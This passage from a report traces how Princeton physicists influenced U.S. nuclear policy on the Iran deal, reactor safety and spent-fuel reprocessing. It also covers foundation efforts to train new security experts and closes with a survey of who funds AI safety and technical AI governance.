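Von Hippel considers the September 2015 Senate vote on the Iran agreement their most important recent success. Opponents of the agreement needed 60 votes to end debate on a resolution against it, and got 58. The coalition and the Princeton physicists had been talking to the offices of three Democratic senators from New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while the American Israel Public Affairs Committee lobbied against the agreement. Robert Menendez voted with the opponents, but Cory Booker and Bob Casey did not. If both had switched, the opponents would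 have had their 60 votes. This does not show that the physicists won the two votes, since President Obama, a Democrat, also wanted them. Even if the resolution had passed, Obama could have vetoed it.

The method depends on local voters. Before a visit to Salt Lake City in 2019, von Hippel found a peace group online, and its leader arranged meetings with the offices of both Utah senators. He and the leader followed up in Washington, but von Hippel doubts that they had a lasting effect, because only the leader was from Utah. That year the American Physical Society agreed to back a plan for about a hundred talks to physicists around the country, partly to find allies in more states.

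According to *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, which covers the protests against nuclear testing and the freeze campaign, activists can influence policy in four ways: by creating electoral pressure, by breaking up the consensus behind a president's policy or changing the majority in Congress, by giving officials ideas they can use, or by working through a foreign government's public diplomacy. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan are an example of the last. Analysts can do little to create electoral pressure, so they needed the activists.

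### Journalists, hearings and old acquaintances

Von Hippel first became known to journalists through a mistake in an official report. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission published a 2,000-page draft study that put the risk of death from reactor accidents close to that from meteorites. *The emperor's new clothes* (von Hippel, 1981) recounts how an American Physical Society group checked the study. The group could not rerun the commission's computer models in one summer, so it used a formula simple enough to solve by hand, in which airborne radioactivity falls with distance as the cloud widens, decays and settles on the ground.

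The physicists' results did not match those of the commission, whose analysts had counted only the radiation dose from the first day after the accident. Most of the dose comes later, from caesium-137 on the ground, which takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The final study corrected the error, but its summary chart hardly changed because it showed only deaths within 60 days. The study's own estimate was several hundred later cancer deaths for each of those. A House subcommittee under Morris Udall held a hearing in 1976 and published a critical report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the study, then appointed reviewers, including three members of the physicists' group. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

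Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The *New York Times* called von Hippel for its first story, and again after Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Other journalists called because the *Times* had. Such a reputation gets an analyst heard when it matters most, but also before anyone knows the facts. In the first two weeks after the Fukushima accident, von Hippel and the regulator's staff both mistakenly believed that used fuel in one of the plant's storage pools was burning.

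He had worried about such fires for years. In a 2003 paper, he and seven co-authors warned that terrorists could drain a pool and set the fuel on fire, and proposed moving fuel into dry casks after five years of cooling. One co-author, the former Energy Department official Robert Alvarez, took the paper to a *Times* reporter. On the day the story appeared, the group briefed a packed room of congressional staff in the Capitol. The regulator rejected the proposal at once, so Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for a second opinion.

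The Academy agreed that terrorists could start a fire and recommended studying each plant's weaknesses before deciding about the casks. But the regulator later calculated that moving the fuel early would cost $50 million per pool and prevent only about $7 million in expected harm. Von Hippel disputes that calculation. The publicity led to an official review of the paper, but the regulator did not adopt the rule the paper proposed.

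Hearings let analysts put their case on the public record. In 2019 Mian suggested a resolution on nuclear weapons to Andrew Zwicker, a Princeton fusion physicist who sat in the New Jersey Assembly. Zwicker held a hearing where members of the group testified. The Assembly then voted 56 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to urge the federal government to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons and take other steps. A state resolution does not bind the federal government, though the nuclear freeze movement had also started with local votes.

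Other contacts took decades to develop. During three years at Stanford, von Hippel taught physics to three future government officials: Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary who consulted him about Iran; John Holdren, who became Obama's science adviser; and James Timbie, the State Department's technical adviser on arms control from 1983 to 2016. He does not claim to have influenced their careers. When Steve Fetter worked in Obama's White House, he and von Hippel sometimes met at a tea shop across the square.

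### The plan to reprocess spent fuel

In February 2006 the Bush administration asked Congress for $250 million to start the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. Used fuel was piling up at American power plants because the government had not opened its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Energy Department wanted to dissolve the fuel, separate out the plutonium and similar elements (a process called reprocessing), and then destroy those elements in a new kind of reactor. The United States and other advanced nuclear countries would lease fuel to countries that agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Supporters said the plan would recover more energy from the fuel and leave less waste to bury.

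*Reprocessing Revisited* (Lyman and von Hippel) explains the main technical objection to reprocessing. Spent fuel is hard to steal because its radiation is deadly. Even after 50 years, a half-ton fuel assembly containing 5 kg of plutonium gives a person a metre away about 10 sieverts an hour. *Managing spent fuel in the United States* (von Hippel 2008) says that 20 minutes of this is lethal. The IAEA considers material "self-protecting" above one sievert an hour. A kilogram of separated plutonium emits about a millionth as much radiation as the assembly, so a thief could carry enough for a bomb in light containers.

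The department answered that its new methods would never produce pure plutonium. But leaving americium and curium mixed with the plutonium would raise the radiation only a hundredfold, to a thousandth of the IAEA's threshold. By 2008 the department preferred to mix the plutonium with only uranium and neptunium, which would protect it even less. A country that owned a reprocessing plant could also use the plant to make bomb material quickly, and inspectors cannot measure the plutonium in a large plant accurately enough to notice a bomb's worth missing.

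Reprocessing also costs about ten times as much as storing the fuel. Von Hippel calculated that the plan would require 40 to 75 of the new reactors, with subsidies of perhaps $40 billion to $150 billion, while the extra storage was costing utilities $300 million to $500 million a year. He thought the plan would also undermine American diplomacy, because since the 1970s the United States had discouraged other countries from reprocessing partly by not doing it at home.

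Princeton's analysts developed the critique with experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and George Mason University. Advocacy groups, including the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigned with them, but the analysts did much of the lobbying too. Von Hippel and Kurokawa report that von Hippel gave about 100 briefings, mostly to congressional staff and mostly between 2005 and 2008. He worked with lobbyists such as Leonor Tomero of the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, who later became a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee. Areva, the French company that hoped to build the plant, was also lobbying the same committees.

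Von Hippel thinks the critical meeting was with David Hobson, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that funds nuclear research, and Peter Visclosky, its senior Democrat. The Union of Concerned Scientists hired a former Republican congressman from New York to arrange it. Von Hippel says he was not politically sophisticated enough to think of this, and has never gained access in that way again. By his account, the two men stopped supporting the plan when they realised that Areva and the administration had misled them about the cost, and it did not go ahead.

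### What the budget records show

A review that the MacArthur Foundation commissioned in 2007 credits the experts and advocacy groups with cutting the plan's proposed 2007 funding by about a third. It relies on congressional staff and advocates, who agreed that the cut would have been impossible without the experts MacArthur supported. MacArthur had paid for the work under review, and the advocates were judging a campaign they had taken part in.

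The budget figures below confirm the size of the cut. Nearly all the money was for one research programme, the Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative. The 2007 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, and the 2008 request and House vote come from its *Nuclear Energy Policy* (2008).

| Budget year | Previous year, $ million | Request | House vote | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
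| 2007 | 79.2 | 243 | 120 | 167.5 |
| 2008 | 167.5 | 395 | 120 | about 179 |

The programme received 31 per cent less than the administration had requested for 2007, but more than twice what it had in 2006. The opponents had slowed its growth. The House wanted to halve the request, and a Senate committee wanted to raise it to $279 million. Congress then failed to pass the usual spending bill and extended the previous year's funding with some changes. It did not vote for the 31 per cent cut, and the final figure comes from the Energy Department's own spending plan.

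The House committee's reasons also differed from Princeton's. AIP's *House Appropriations Committee Report Language* (2006), a science policy bulletin, quotes the committee as saying it "strongly endorses the concept of recycling spent nuclear fuel". The committee complained that the department had not estimated the plan's full cost or described the waste it would produce, and had left out temporary storage for spent fuel, which the committee wanted soon. The complaint about cost resembled the outsiders' argument, but the committee still wanted reprocessing. A year earlier, Fetter and von Hippel's *Is U.S. Reprocessing Worth The Risk?* had described Hobson as leading the supporters of reprocessing in the House.

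The critical meeting probably took place in 2006, since Hobson lost the chairmanship in January 2007, when the Democrats took control of the House. Von Hippel does not say whether the meeting came before or after the House voted in May 2006.

Congress did more to stop the plan in the following two years. In June 2007 the House committee called it "at best premature". A National Academy review panel then unanimously advised against going ahead with it, and in December Congress barred spending on the construction of new plants. For 2009 the House committee recommended no further money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Nuclear Power and Fuel Cycle Technologies* (2008). The Obama administration did not revive the plan. The outsiders probably helped make Congress doubt the cost estimates, but the Academy, which was not a long-standing opponent of reprocessing, gave members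 a reason to stop the plan.

### A neutral centre in Washington

MacArthur also funded a neutral way of reaching Congress, the Center for Science, Technology and Security Policy at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association is a large scientific society that already briefed members of Congress on other subjects. The centre was supposed to bring university research to officials and tell researchers what officials needed to know. MacArthur's reviewers found that it did the first better than the second.

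The association's clearest success was a task force on the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design for American nuclear weapons. The task force included several experts from university groups that MacArthur supported. Its report received wide press coverage, and the House subcommittee that funds nuclear weapons cited it when deciding on the programme. Members of Congress who had not taken a side could quote the association without seeming to join a campaign.

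Well-known researchers at the leading universities respected the centre but did not need it, because they already had contacts in Washington. Newer university groups needed more help than it gave them. The reviewers thought influence depends on trust between individual experts and officials, and that an intermediary can introduce people but cannot maintain the relationship for them. Neutrality also made it hard for the centre to work on the most controversial subjects. It could not have hired a former congressman to help stop a reprocessing plant, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did.

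### Pressure from funders, industry and government

The Princeton group never claimed to be neutral, and it nearly lost an important grant in the 1970s as a result. The head of the Ford Foundation's international programme was used to less crusading groups, such as Harvard's, and worried that Princeton's was "too ideological". Von Hippel told her that the group was ideological, because it was against nuclear war, and this seems to have satisfied her.

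Ford then paid for a critique of breeder reactors, which angered the nuclear industry. David Rossin, an official at Commonwealth Edison, a large electricity company in Chicago, wrote to Bundy at Ford and to Princeton's president that the work would not meet the standard Princeton expected of undergraduates. Bundy invited Rossin and the group to his office to debate it. Von Hippel says Rossin mostly attacked them personally and did not persuade Bundy. This is only one side's account, but Bundy handled the complaint well by letting Rossin make his case in front of the people he was criticising.

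The Princeton group was right on the main factual question, which was how fast electricity demand would grow. The government wanted breeders because it expected uranium to run short. In 1974 it forecast that by 2020 nuclear plants would generate ten times as much electricity as all American power plants did in 1980. In 2020 American nuclear plants generated about a third of that 1980 total. The group argued in 1976 that demand would grow much more slowly than the government expected. The industry answered with a 400-page study based on a large economic model, whose owners kept its workings secret. The Princeton physicists examined the model's assumptions and found that one was a fall of about 40 per cent in electricity prices by 2000, when most of the industry expected prices to rise. By 1980 the industry had cut its own growth forecast from more than 5 per cent a year to 3.5 per cent.

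Government money has divided the group. Glaser brought in most of it. Von Hippel says in the Wilson Center interview that Mian did not want to be compromised by it. Von Hippel minds it less, but he knows that in return the government wanted the university consortium that included Princeton to produce graduates who would work in the weapons laboratories.

Even a small amount of funding can cause problems for a scientist later. In 2018 Jungmin Kang, a former Princeton postdoc, became head of South Korea's nuclear safety regulator. A government research institute whose reprocessing plans he opposed discovered that its grant money had paid for his trip to a conference in 2015. South Korean rules disqualify anyone who has taken such money in the previous three years, and he lost the job after ten months. The MacArthur Foundation then gave him two years' funding to fight the institute's plans.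 This made him independent of the institute, but his new funder also wanted him to succeed.

### Whether activism biases the analysis

A group that hires activists may reach the conclusions it hopes for, because people with strong convictions could be less likely to look for mistakes in results they like. Kang told von Hippel at their first meeting that he hated plutonium, and von Hippel invited him to Princeton. Von Hippel believes conviction helps because people who know what they want spend less time deciding what to work on.

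Von Hippel accuses most think tanks of "answer analysis", his term for work that supports a conclusion someone has already chosen. His own group, which has opposed plutonium fuel since the 1970s, is open to the same charge. In *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (von Hippel, 1995), he recalls providing "analytical ammunition" to the Carter White House after it had decided to cancel a demonstration breeder reactor. In his defence, the group had published its case against breeders before Carter took office.

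He also calls himself an "activist policy-physicist" there, so readers know which way he leans. That is more honest than posing as neutral, but it does not help readers find errors, whereas publishing the calculations does. The dose and cost figures in the reprocessing dispute are simple enough for an opponent to check, unlike the industry's secret model of electricity demand. However, checking them would not reveal a bias in the choice of subject, because a group can get every number right while studying only the dangers of plutonium.

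Peer review protects independence less than it appears to. The 2003 paper on spent-fuel pools appeared in *Science & Global Security*, a journal that von Hippel co-founded and MacArthur helped to fund. Klaus Janberg, a co-author, had headed a German company that pioneered storing spent fuel in casks. Lobbyists for cask makers promoted the paper in Congress because its proposal would have brought forward the sale of 2,000 to 3,000 casks.

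The Academy's first review was a better test of independence because the Academy kept the paper's authors off the panel. The panel confirmed the danger but did not simply endorse the paper's remedy. When Congress asked the Academy to revisit the question after Fukushima, two of the authors, von Hippel and Jan Beyea, joined the study.

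## Creating posts for a new generation of scientists

Most of the physicists in these disputes began their careers during the Cold War, and by 2000 many were close to retirement. Some thirty years earlier, McGeorge Bundy at the Ford Foundation had worried about who would succeed them. In 2003 the MacArthur Foundation made the largest deliberate attempt so far to address this, committing more than $50 million over six years to its Science, Technology and Security Initiative. Much of the money would help universities create jobs for scientists and engineers who wanted to work on security policy.

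The MacArthur Foundation newsletter *Rethinking Global Security* (2004) used a case to explain why some of these experts should work outside government. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a secret nuclear test because seismometers had recorded a tremor near a former Soviet test site. Independent seismologists concluded from the data that the tremor was an undersea earthquake, and the government withdrew the accusation. Von Hippel thought that without the seismologists, the United States would have faced new pressure to resume its own tests.

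### Why young physicists stayed away

Academic careers depend on tenure, a permanent appointment that a university usually grants on the advice of the candidate's own department. Von Hippel complained that physics departments did not regard nuclear weapons policy analysis as physics, and that molecular biologists took the same view of work on biological weapons. He said that many physicists advised the government on weapons, but few taught the subject or did unclassified research on it at their own universities. Clifford Singer, who ran the arms control programme at the University of Illinois, agreed that scientists who worked across disciplines had found it hard to get tenure.

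The shortage of posts discouraged students from entering the field. Judith Reppy of Cornell's peace studies programme said that Cornell did not have a single doctoral candidate studying nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003). She told MacArthur that many universities asked anyone interested in policy, "Why aren't you in the lab?" Young scientists had families and mortgages, and could not count on finding another job when a grant ran out. The shortage also perpetuated itself, because having few professors in the field meant that few people were trained to succeed them.

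Von Hippel knew of no new faculty appointment in the field in the United States since the end of the Cold War. The MacArthur Foundation reported in its newsletter that there had been none for almost two decades, which would mean since about 1984, when von Hippel joined the Princeton faculty. Both claims are impressions, since nobody seems to have counted the appointments. The foundation said when it first announced the initiative that the number of experts in the field had been falling for 20 years. That is harder to believe, because in the 1980s Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur itself were paying universities to build centres for arms control.

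Money was short because the fall in technology shares after 2000 had shrunk many foundations' endowments, and in the autumn of 2001 both the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Merck Company Foundation stopped funding international security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation funded by AOL Time Warner stock, lost millions of dollars and stopped considering unsolicited proposals. Kennette Benedict, who ran MacArthur's peace and security programme, said that MacArthur felt a large obligation to stay in the field because W. Alton Jones had left. MacArthur asked scientists and other funders what it should do, and many recommended strengthening university centres.

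### Nine universities

MacArthur invited proposals from several universities and did not expect some of them, such as Georgia Tech's suggestion of a tenured post. The table gives the first-round grants as Physics Today reported them in March 2003. All the grants covered three years except MIT's, which covered two.

| University | Grant | Main purpose | Tenured post planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | $1,350,000 | New faculty in the physical and biological sciences | Yes |
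| Illinois | $1,350,000 | Adding biological, chemical and computer threats to its arms control work | Yes |
| Stanford | $1,350,000 | Nuclear smuggling and the protection of fissile material | No |
| Georgia Tech | $1,250,000 | A new post, and fellowships for scientists and engineers | Yes |
| Maryland | $1,200,000 | Arms control based on sharing information | No |
| Carnegie Mellon | $1,160,000 | Society's vulnerability to terrorist attack | Yes |
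| Cornell | $1,100,000 | A new post, and research on the spread of weapons | Yes |
| Harvard | $946,000 | Six fellowships in nuclear security | No |
| MIT | $707,000 | Missile defence, fissile material and weapons in space | No |

These come to about $10.4 million. In August the MacArthur Foundation reported a total of more than $12 million, because by then it listed larger sums for MIT and Princeton. Princeton's extra $600,000 matches the grant it received in 2001 for training researchers, so MacArthur probably counted that grant as part of the initiative.

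The jobs were meant to form a career path. Graduate stipends and postdoctoral places would produce candidates for the tenured posts, and mid-career scientists could try policy research for three months to a year. The foundation aimed to pay for 100 of these temporary places. All nine universities hoped to double or triple the number of doctorates they awarded in the field. Those that created tenured posts promised to keep paying for them even if MacArthur stopped after three years. This was the most valuable part of the design, because a foundation that pays for a professor's first few years can get several decades of work.

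Physics Today reported five tenured posts in the first round, while MacArthur promised ten in its August announcement. Ten was the target for the whole six years, according to the newsletter, which largely explains the difference. But the figure of five may have been a count of universities rather than posts, since five universities planned tenured posts and Princeton wanted two. In a second round in 2006, MacArthur gave Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Georgia Tech about $2 million each for five years. It said this money would support one tenured post at Cornell and two at Georgia Tech, but not whether these included the posts promised in 2003. If Illinois and Carnegie Mellon created one each, the announcements describe between seven and nine posts, fewer than the target of ten.

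MacArthur also gave just over $2 million to institutions abroad. King's College London received more than half of this, $1.2 million, to start a science and security programme in its war studies department. In Russia, the Center for Policy Studies received $600,000 to teach engineering and physics students alongside future diplomats, and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology received $177,000 for a course on the technical side of arms control. Two Chinese institutions received about $50,000 each. Pavel Podvig, a physicist at the Moscow institute, said that outside money mattered there beyond the training it paid for, as an endorsement of independent expertise in a society where people doubted that they could influence the government.

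About $8 million more went to 17 policy institutes and projects in the first year, including $1.2 million to the Federation of American Scientists and $641,000 to the Union of Concerned Scientists. MacArthur and Carnegie also paid for most of the Jefferson Science Fellows programme, which brought scientists into the State Department for a year and kept them on call for another five. The programme avoided the tenure problem by taking only people who already had tenure, so it helped diplomats but not young physicists looking for jobs.

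### The 2007 review

Halfway through the initiative, MacArthur commissioned an outside review from George Lopez of the University of Notre Dame and David Hart of George Mason University. Fanton, the foundation's president, told grantees in 2007 that he wanted to know whether MacArthur had created a network or was "mainly supporting good work that was already underway". The reviewers used earlier assessments of individual grants, figures from the universities, searches of news databases and interviews with policymakers. Their criticism deserves more weight than their praise, because MacArthur was paying them and Hart's university employed some of the experts they described as influential.

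The reviewers expected that, by the end of the grants, the initiative would reach 60 to 70 per cent of its goal of adding 100 professionals to the field. They based this forecast on what the universities reported. In its summary of the review, the MacArthur Foundation also said that the initiative had directly supported about three dozen graduate students and postdocs. Fanton's figure that year was more than 150, along with 18 more senior scientists.

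The reviewers must have counted differently from the foundation. Georgia Tech used its first grant to set up a fellowship in which scientists and engineers studied security policy. Its *Fourth Annual Report of the Sam Nunn Security Program* (2007) lists 23 fellows over 15 months, all but two of them graduate students or postdocs. Those fellows alone would make up more than half of the reviewers' three dozen. Fanton's number probably includes everyone who took part in something MacArthur paid for, while the reviewers' number probably includes only people whose salary or stipend the foundation paid.

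The Georgia Tech fellows attended a seminar, visited the Central Intelligence Agency and a nuclear weapons site, and briefed a North Korean diplomat on policies for dealing with North Korean weapons. Most were still working towards doctorates in science or engineering. This is a good education for an engineer who may one day advise an official, but few people would say it makes someone an arms control expert.

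Most of the new professionals worked on nuclear weapons and space. The reviewers concluded that MacArthur had not yet built a sizable community outside those subjects, partly because it had funded them for so long. Biology was the clearest gap. Policymakers told the reviewers they did not see MacArthur's grantees as central to the debate about the misuse of genetic engineering, although groups at Cornell, Maryland and Princeton had taken part in it.

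John Hamre, a former Pentagon official who ran a Washington think tank, had explained this in the newsletter by saying that biologists had never had a Manhattan Project, so they had no tradition of working on national security and no sense of guilt or alarm to motivate them. Larry Wein and his colleagues at Stanford were among the exceptions. They worked out that the fastest way to save lives after an anthrax attack was to hand out antibiotics quickly, and Wein proposed that postal workers deliver them under police escort. Several cities tested or adopted the idea, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Bringing Science to Bear on Security Policy*. But it is much easier to persuade a city to adopt a plan for responding to an attack than to persuade biologists to accept limits on research.

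The reviewers also thought that MacArthur had spread its money too thinly, and Georgia Tech's annual report supports this. Its researchers studied computer security in Rwanda and Tunisia, the use of information technology by Liberia's truth commission, drones in the US Air Force, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. People working on such different topics would have had little to discuss with one another, and the reviewers found little joint work between universities either. This suggests, in answer to Fanton's question, that the initiative was closer to a collection of separate programmes than to a network.

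They were most sceptical about science departments, where they doubted that a young researcher in security policy could do well and thought that even tenured scholars might be uncomfortable. Schools of public policy looked more promising. Princeton had already put its new posts in its policy school, and Georgia Tech had placed its programme in a school of international affairs. Von Hippel had been right about the obstacle in physics departments. Four years of grants had not removed it, and the universities that succeeded had set up their posts and programmes elsewhere.

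### What each new expert cost

Dividing $50 million by 100 professionals gives a planned cost of $500,000 each. If only 60 to 70 joined the field, the cost rises to about $710,000 to $830,000 each. These figures would be a poor estimate of what a foundation would pay to repeat the exercise.

Much of the $50 million went to other purposes, including a magazine, a centre in Washington, studies of missile defence and meetings with foreign scientists. Counting only the two announced rounds of university grants, about $20 million in all, lowers the cost to roughly $290,000 to $340,000 per person. Even those grants paid partly for research.

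The average also gives a one-year postdoc the same weight as a professor with thirty years of work ahead of him. The university pays nearly all the cost of the professor, and MacArthur's figures exclude what it pays. It is also unclear how many of these people the grants added to the field, since some would have entered it anyway and others were already in it. Princeton used its 2003 grant to recruit Christopher Chyba, who arrived in July 2005 as co-director of its program, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Science, security program gets $2.2m*. He had been co-director of Stanford's security centre, which had its own grant from the initiative. His move strengthened Princeton, particularly in biology, but it added an expert to the field only if Stanford replaced him.

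### Leaving the university

Many of the graduate students told the reviewers they did not expect to stay in academic research, because there were too few permanent jobs. Those who had already left were working in think tanks, advocacy groups and other organisations outside universities, and they impressed the reviewers. The reviewers wrote that the initiative had "supported pathways out of science" and into security studies. One reason is that a physics doctorate impresses people in Washington for many years, while a researcher who stops publishing in physics soon loses standing among physicists.

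MacArthur had said it wanted university-based researchers, so by its own test this was a partial failure. That shouldn't be the only test, though, because the foundation created the posts to get independent advice to policymakers, and an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists can give it as well as a professor can. Edwin Lyman, the postdoc who once offered to work at Princeton for nothing, has given such advice there for years. Analysts in such organisations also don't have to spend half their time teaching or convince a physics department that their work counts as physics.

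The stronger objection is that an analyst who moves to a think tank usually stops training successors, because think tanks do not award doctorates. The job also tends to depend on grants, as became plain when MacArthur left the nuclear field. George Atkinson, the chemist and physicist who started the Jefferson fellowships, said that scientists who work mainly on policy also lose touch with advances in their own subjects. Organisations outside universities therefore need a steady supply of people who have recently worked in laboratories, and only universities can train them.

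Dylan Spaulding, a critic of the government's plans for new plutonium pits, shows why that recent experience is useful. He used to study how planets form by compressing minerals with shock waves, at some of the facilities that weapons scientists use. He now assesses the unclassified evidence on ageing plutonium, and knows what kind of data the weapons laboratories can collect. In Feder (2026), *Dylan Spaulding merges science and politics to push for nuclear peace*, he explains that he did not want to do weapons research and that starting a university laboratory would have required expensive equipment. In 2022 the Union of Concerned Scientists advertised a post that he could do from California. He says there are few full-time science policy jobs outside Washington, so he was lucky to find it.

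### What lasted

It is hard to tell whether the universities kept their promise about the tenured posts, because MacArthur's announcements name the universities but seldom the people they hired. At Princeton, the posts did not secure the succession, which still depended on grants in 2023. Sébastien Philippe, who von Hippel hoped would lead the program after Mian, has since moved to the University of Wisconsin, according to the program for the group's 2026 summer school. His move is a loss for Princeton, but the field will gain if Wisconsin builds a group around him.

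Junior posts have changed less. Princeton University recently advertised a postdoctoral position in the program for 12 months, with possible renewal, at $65,000 to $72,000 a year. Harvard's fellowships have also continued since the initiative ended, but the Belfer Center's *Managing the Atom Fellowship* now invites historians, economists and lawyers as well as physicists and engineers. The center warns applicants from industry and the national laboratories that its salaries are unlikely to match what they earn.

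Mian and von Hippel report that some of Princeton's former students and visitors have founded their own programmes, in the United States and abroad, and that collaborations with others have lasted for whole careers. Others reached the field through several of the institutions that MacArthur supported. Tong Zhao studied physics and international relations at Tsinghua and took his doctorate at Georgia Tech. He now works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and is an associate editor of *Science & Global Security*. His published biography does not mention MacArthur grants paying for his training, and it would be a mistake to credit the initiative with everyone who passed through a university it funded.

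### The Princeton School

A school for younger scientists is a cheaper way of finding successors, and it predates the initiative. In the late 1980s von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, the Soviet physicist who had helped to arrange the warhead measurements in the Black Sea, noticed that hardly any younger Russian scientists knew about arms control. In September 1989 the Princeton group and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology held an eight-day school outside Moscow. Princeton hosted the second one the following summer. Small groups of Chinese scientists came to the early meetings, and in 1992 the school was held in Shanghai. The Union of Concerned Scientists led it from then until 2019. Princeton took over again in 2020 and renamed it the Princeton School on Science and Global Security.

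More than 500 people from over 40 countries have attended since 1989, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Recent classes have been small, with 22 participants in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Most are graduate students, postdocs or junior faculty in science, engineering or mathematics. The organisers pay for travel, meals and rooms. Everyone must give a technical talk, so participants spend much of the week questioning one another's research.

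In July 2026 the school met for the first time at the ICTP, an international physics institute in Trieste, Italy. Von Hippel, Glaser and Mian lectured on fissile material, the technology of nuclear weapons and the treaty that bans them. Other speakers discussed how Ghana had converted a research reactor from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, when a satellite counts as a weapon, and how to design secure AI agents.

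A week is enough to interest a scientist in the subject but not to train an analyst. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025) quotes a postdoc who called the school "transformative" and a fusion researcher who attended twice. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so a list of what the 500 participants did afterwards would be more informative. At least some stayed in the field, because former participants were among the 16 established researchers and journalists who taught at the school in 2025.

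### The Physicists Coalition

In 2020 Stewart Prager of Princeton, Steve Fetter, von Hippel, Mian, Glaser and Philippe founded the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction to recruit other physicists, with support from the American Physical Society. The six physicists offered to speak about nuclear weapons at physics departments' regular lectures by visitors. Johnson reported for the society that year that they would then stay for further discussion and try to sign up new members. Some of the founders wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Once More Into the Breach* that physicists have inherited a special credibility on nuclear questions, "perhaps more than we deserve".

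The pandemic moved the visits online, which made them quicker. By March 2021 the team had spoken at 60 universities and had 340 members, according to slides by the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction. Membership reached nearly 1,000 in 2023 and about 1,500 by October 2024. The slides describe the members as citizen-scientists rather than experts. Members keep their jobs in physics and are asked to spend a little time contacting Congress. The society arranges the meetings.

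Their first campaign was to extend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments extended it in early 2021, but Joe Biden had already said during his election campaign that he would do so. The treaty has since expired. In Peace Magazine's *Physicists Against the Bomb* (2024), Prager says many physicists care only about their research, and he wants "advocates, not just people on a mailing list".

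The Arms Control Association now hosts the coalition and employs a manager for it, one of the association's only ten staff, according to its *Forging a Safer Path in the New Nuclear Era* (2026). The association runs on about $1.6 million a year, not much more than MacArthur gave each of several universities in its first round. Such an organisation can reach far more physicists than the 2003 initiative did, but it does not give them jobs.

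A one-year fellowship helps a few young physicists and engineers change fields. Fellows write a policy memorandum with a senior expert and can attend a workshop in Washington, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *2023 Next-Generation Fellowship* notice. One fellow, Roohi Dalal, has a doctorate in astronomy. She now works on space security at Princeton, and lectured on it at the school in Trieste.

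## Who pays for technical AI governance, and what the money buys

AI safety now attracts far more philanthropic money than nuclear arms control does, but only a small part of it goes to technical governance. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, AI security and training people for both, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly twice what the Carnegie Corporation has given to nuclear security since 1983.

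Much of this money pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Coefficient's technical safety team granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving. This was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, and more than MacArthur spent on its whole nuclear "Big Bet".

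Technical governance was one of six subjects in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Coefficient's definition of technical governance includes compute governance, tests of AI models, security standards and the protection of models from theft. Its published totals don't list this work separately, so finding out how much funding the work receives means looking at individual grants.

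### The other funders

Longview Philanthropy, which also helped set up the nuclear consortium, directed more than $50 million to all its causes in 2025 and may direct about $350 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety that year but could give about $250 million in 2026.

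Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund, gives smaller sums to university researchers. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* mentions a $500,000 award to three of the university's computer scientists for AI safety research. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes the foundation's latest call for proposals, which covers predicting and controlling risky behaviour in AI systems but not checking what a data centre is doing.

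On rough estimates, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the main funders' AI safety money in 2025 and will supply about 56 per cent in 2026. Its share is falling because the other funders' giving is growing faster. MacArthur's exit from nuclear work did serious damage even though it had supplied less than half of the philanthropic money, so the damage would probably be worse if Coefficient stopped funding AI safety.

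Unlike the Union of Concerned Scientists, AI safety groups have few small donors to fall back on. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to the general public, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. Longview has announced that the fund is closing after four years.

Governments pay for some related work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency plans to fund cryptography and secure hardware through a programme called Scaling Trust. The tools are mainly meant to let AI agents deal safely with one another, but inspectors would need similar ones. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes another British scheme, which funds research on AI security and safety. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation in the nuclear consortium, made five grants in the first half of 2026, some of them to help official bodies test AI models. It argues that the American,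 British and European testing bodies are too small to do their basic jobs without outside experts.

### Core support for policy institutes

RAND, the think tank that once calculated nuclear casualties for the Air Force, received some of the earliest large gifts for AI policy. Open Philanthropy first gave it $5.5 million for a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million more in August 2024. These three gifts total $22 million, and RAND received at least one more in July 2024.

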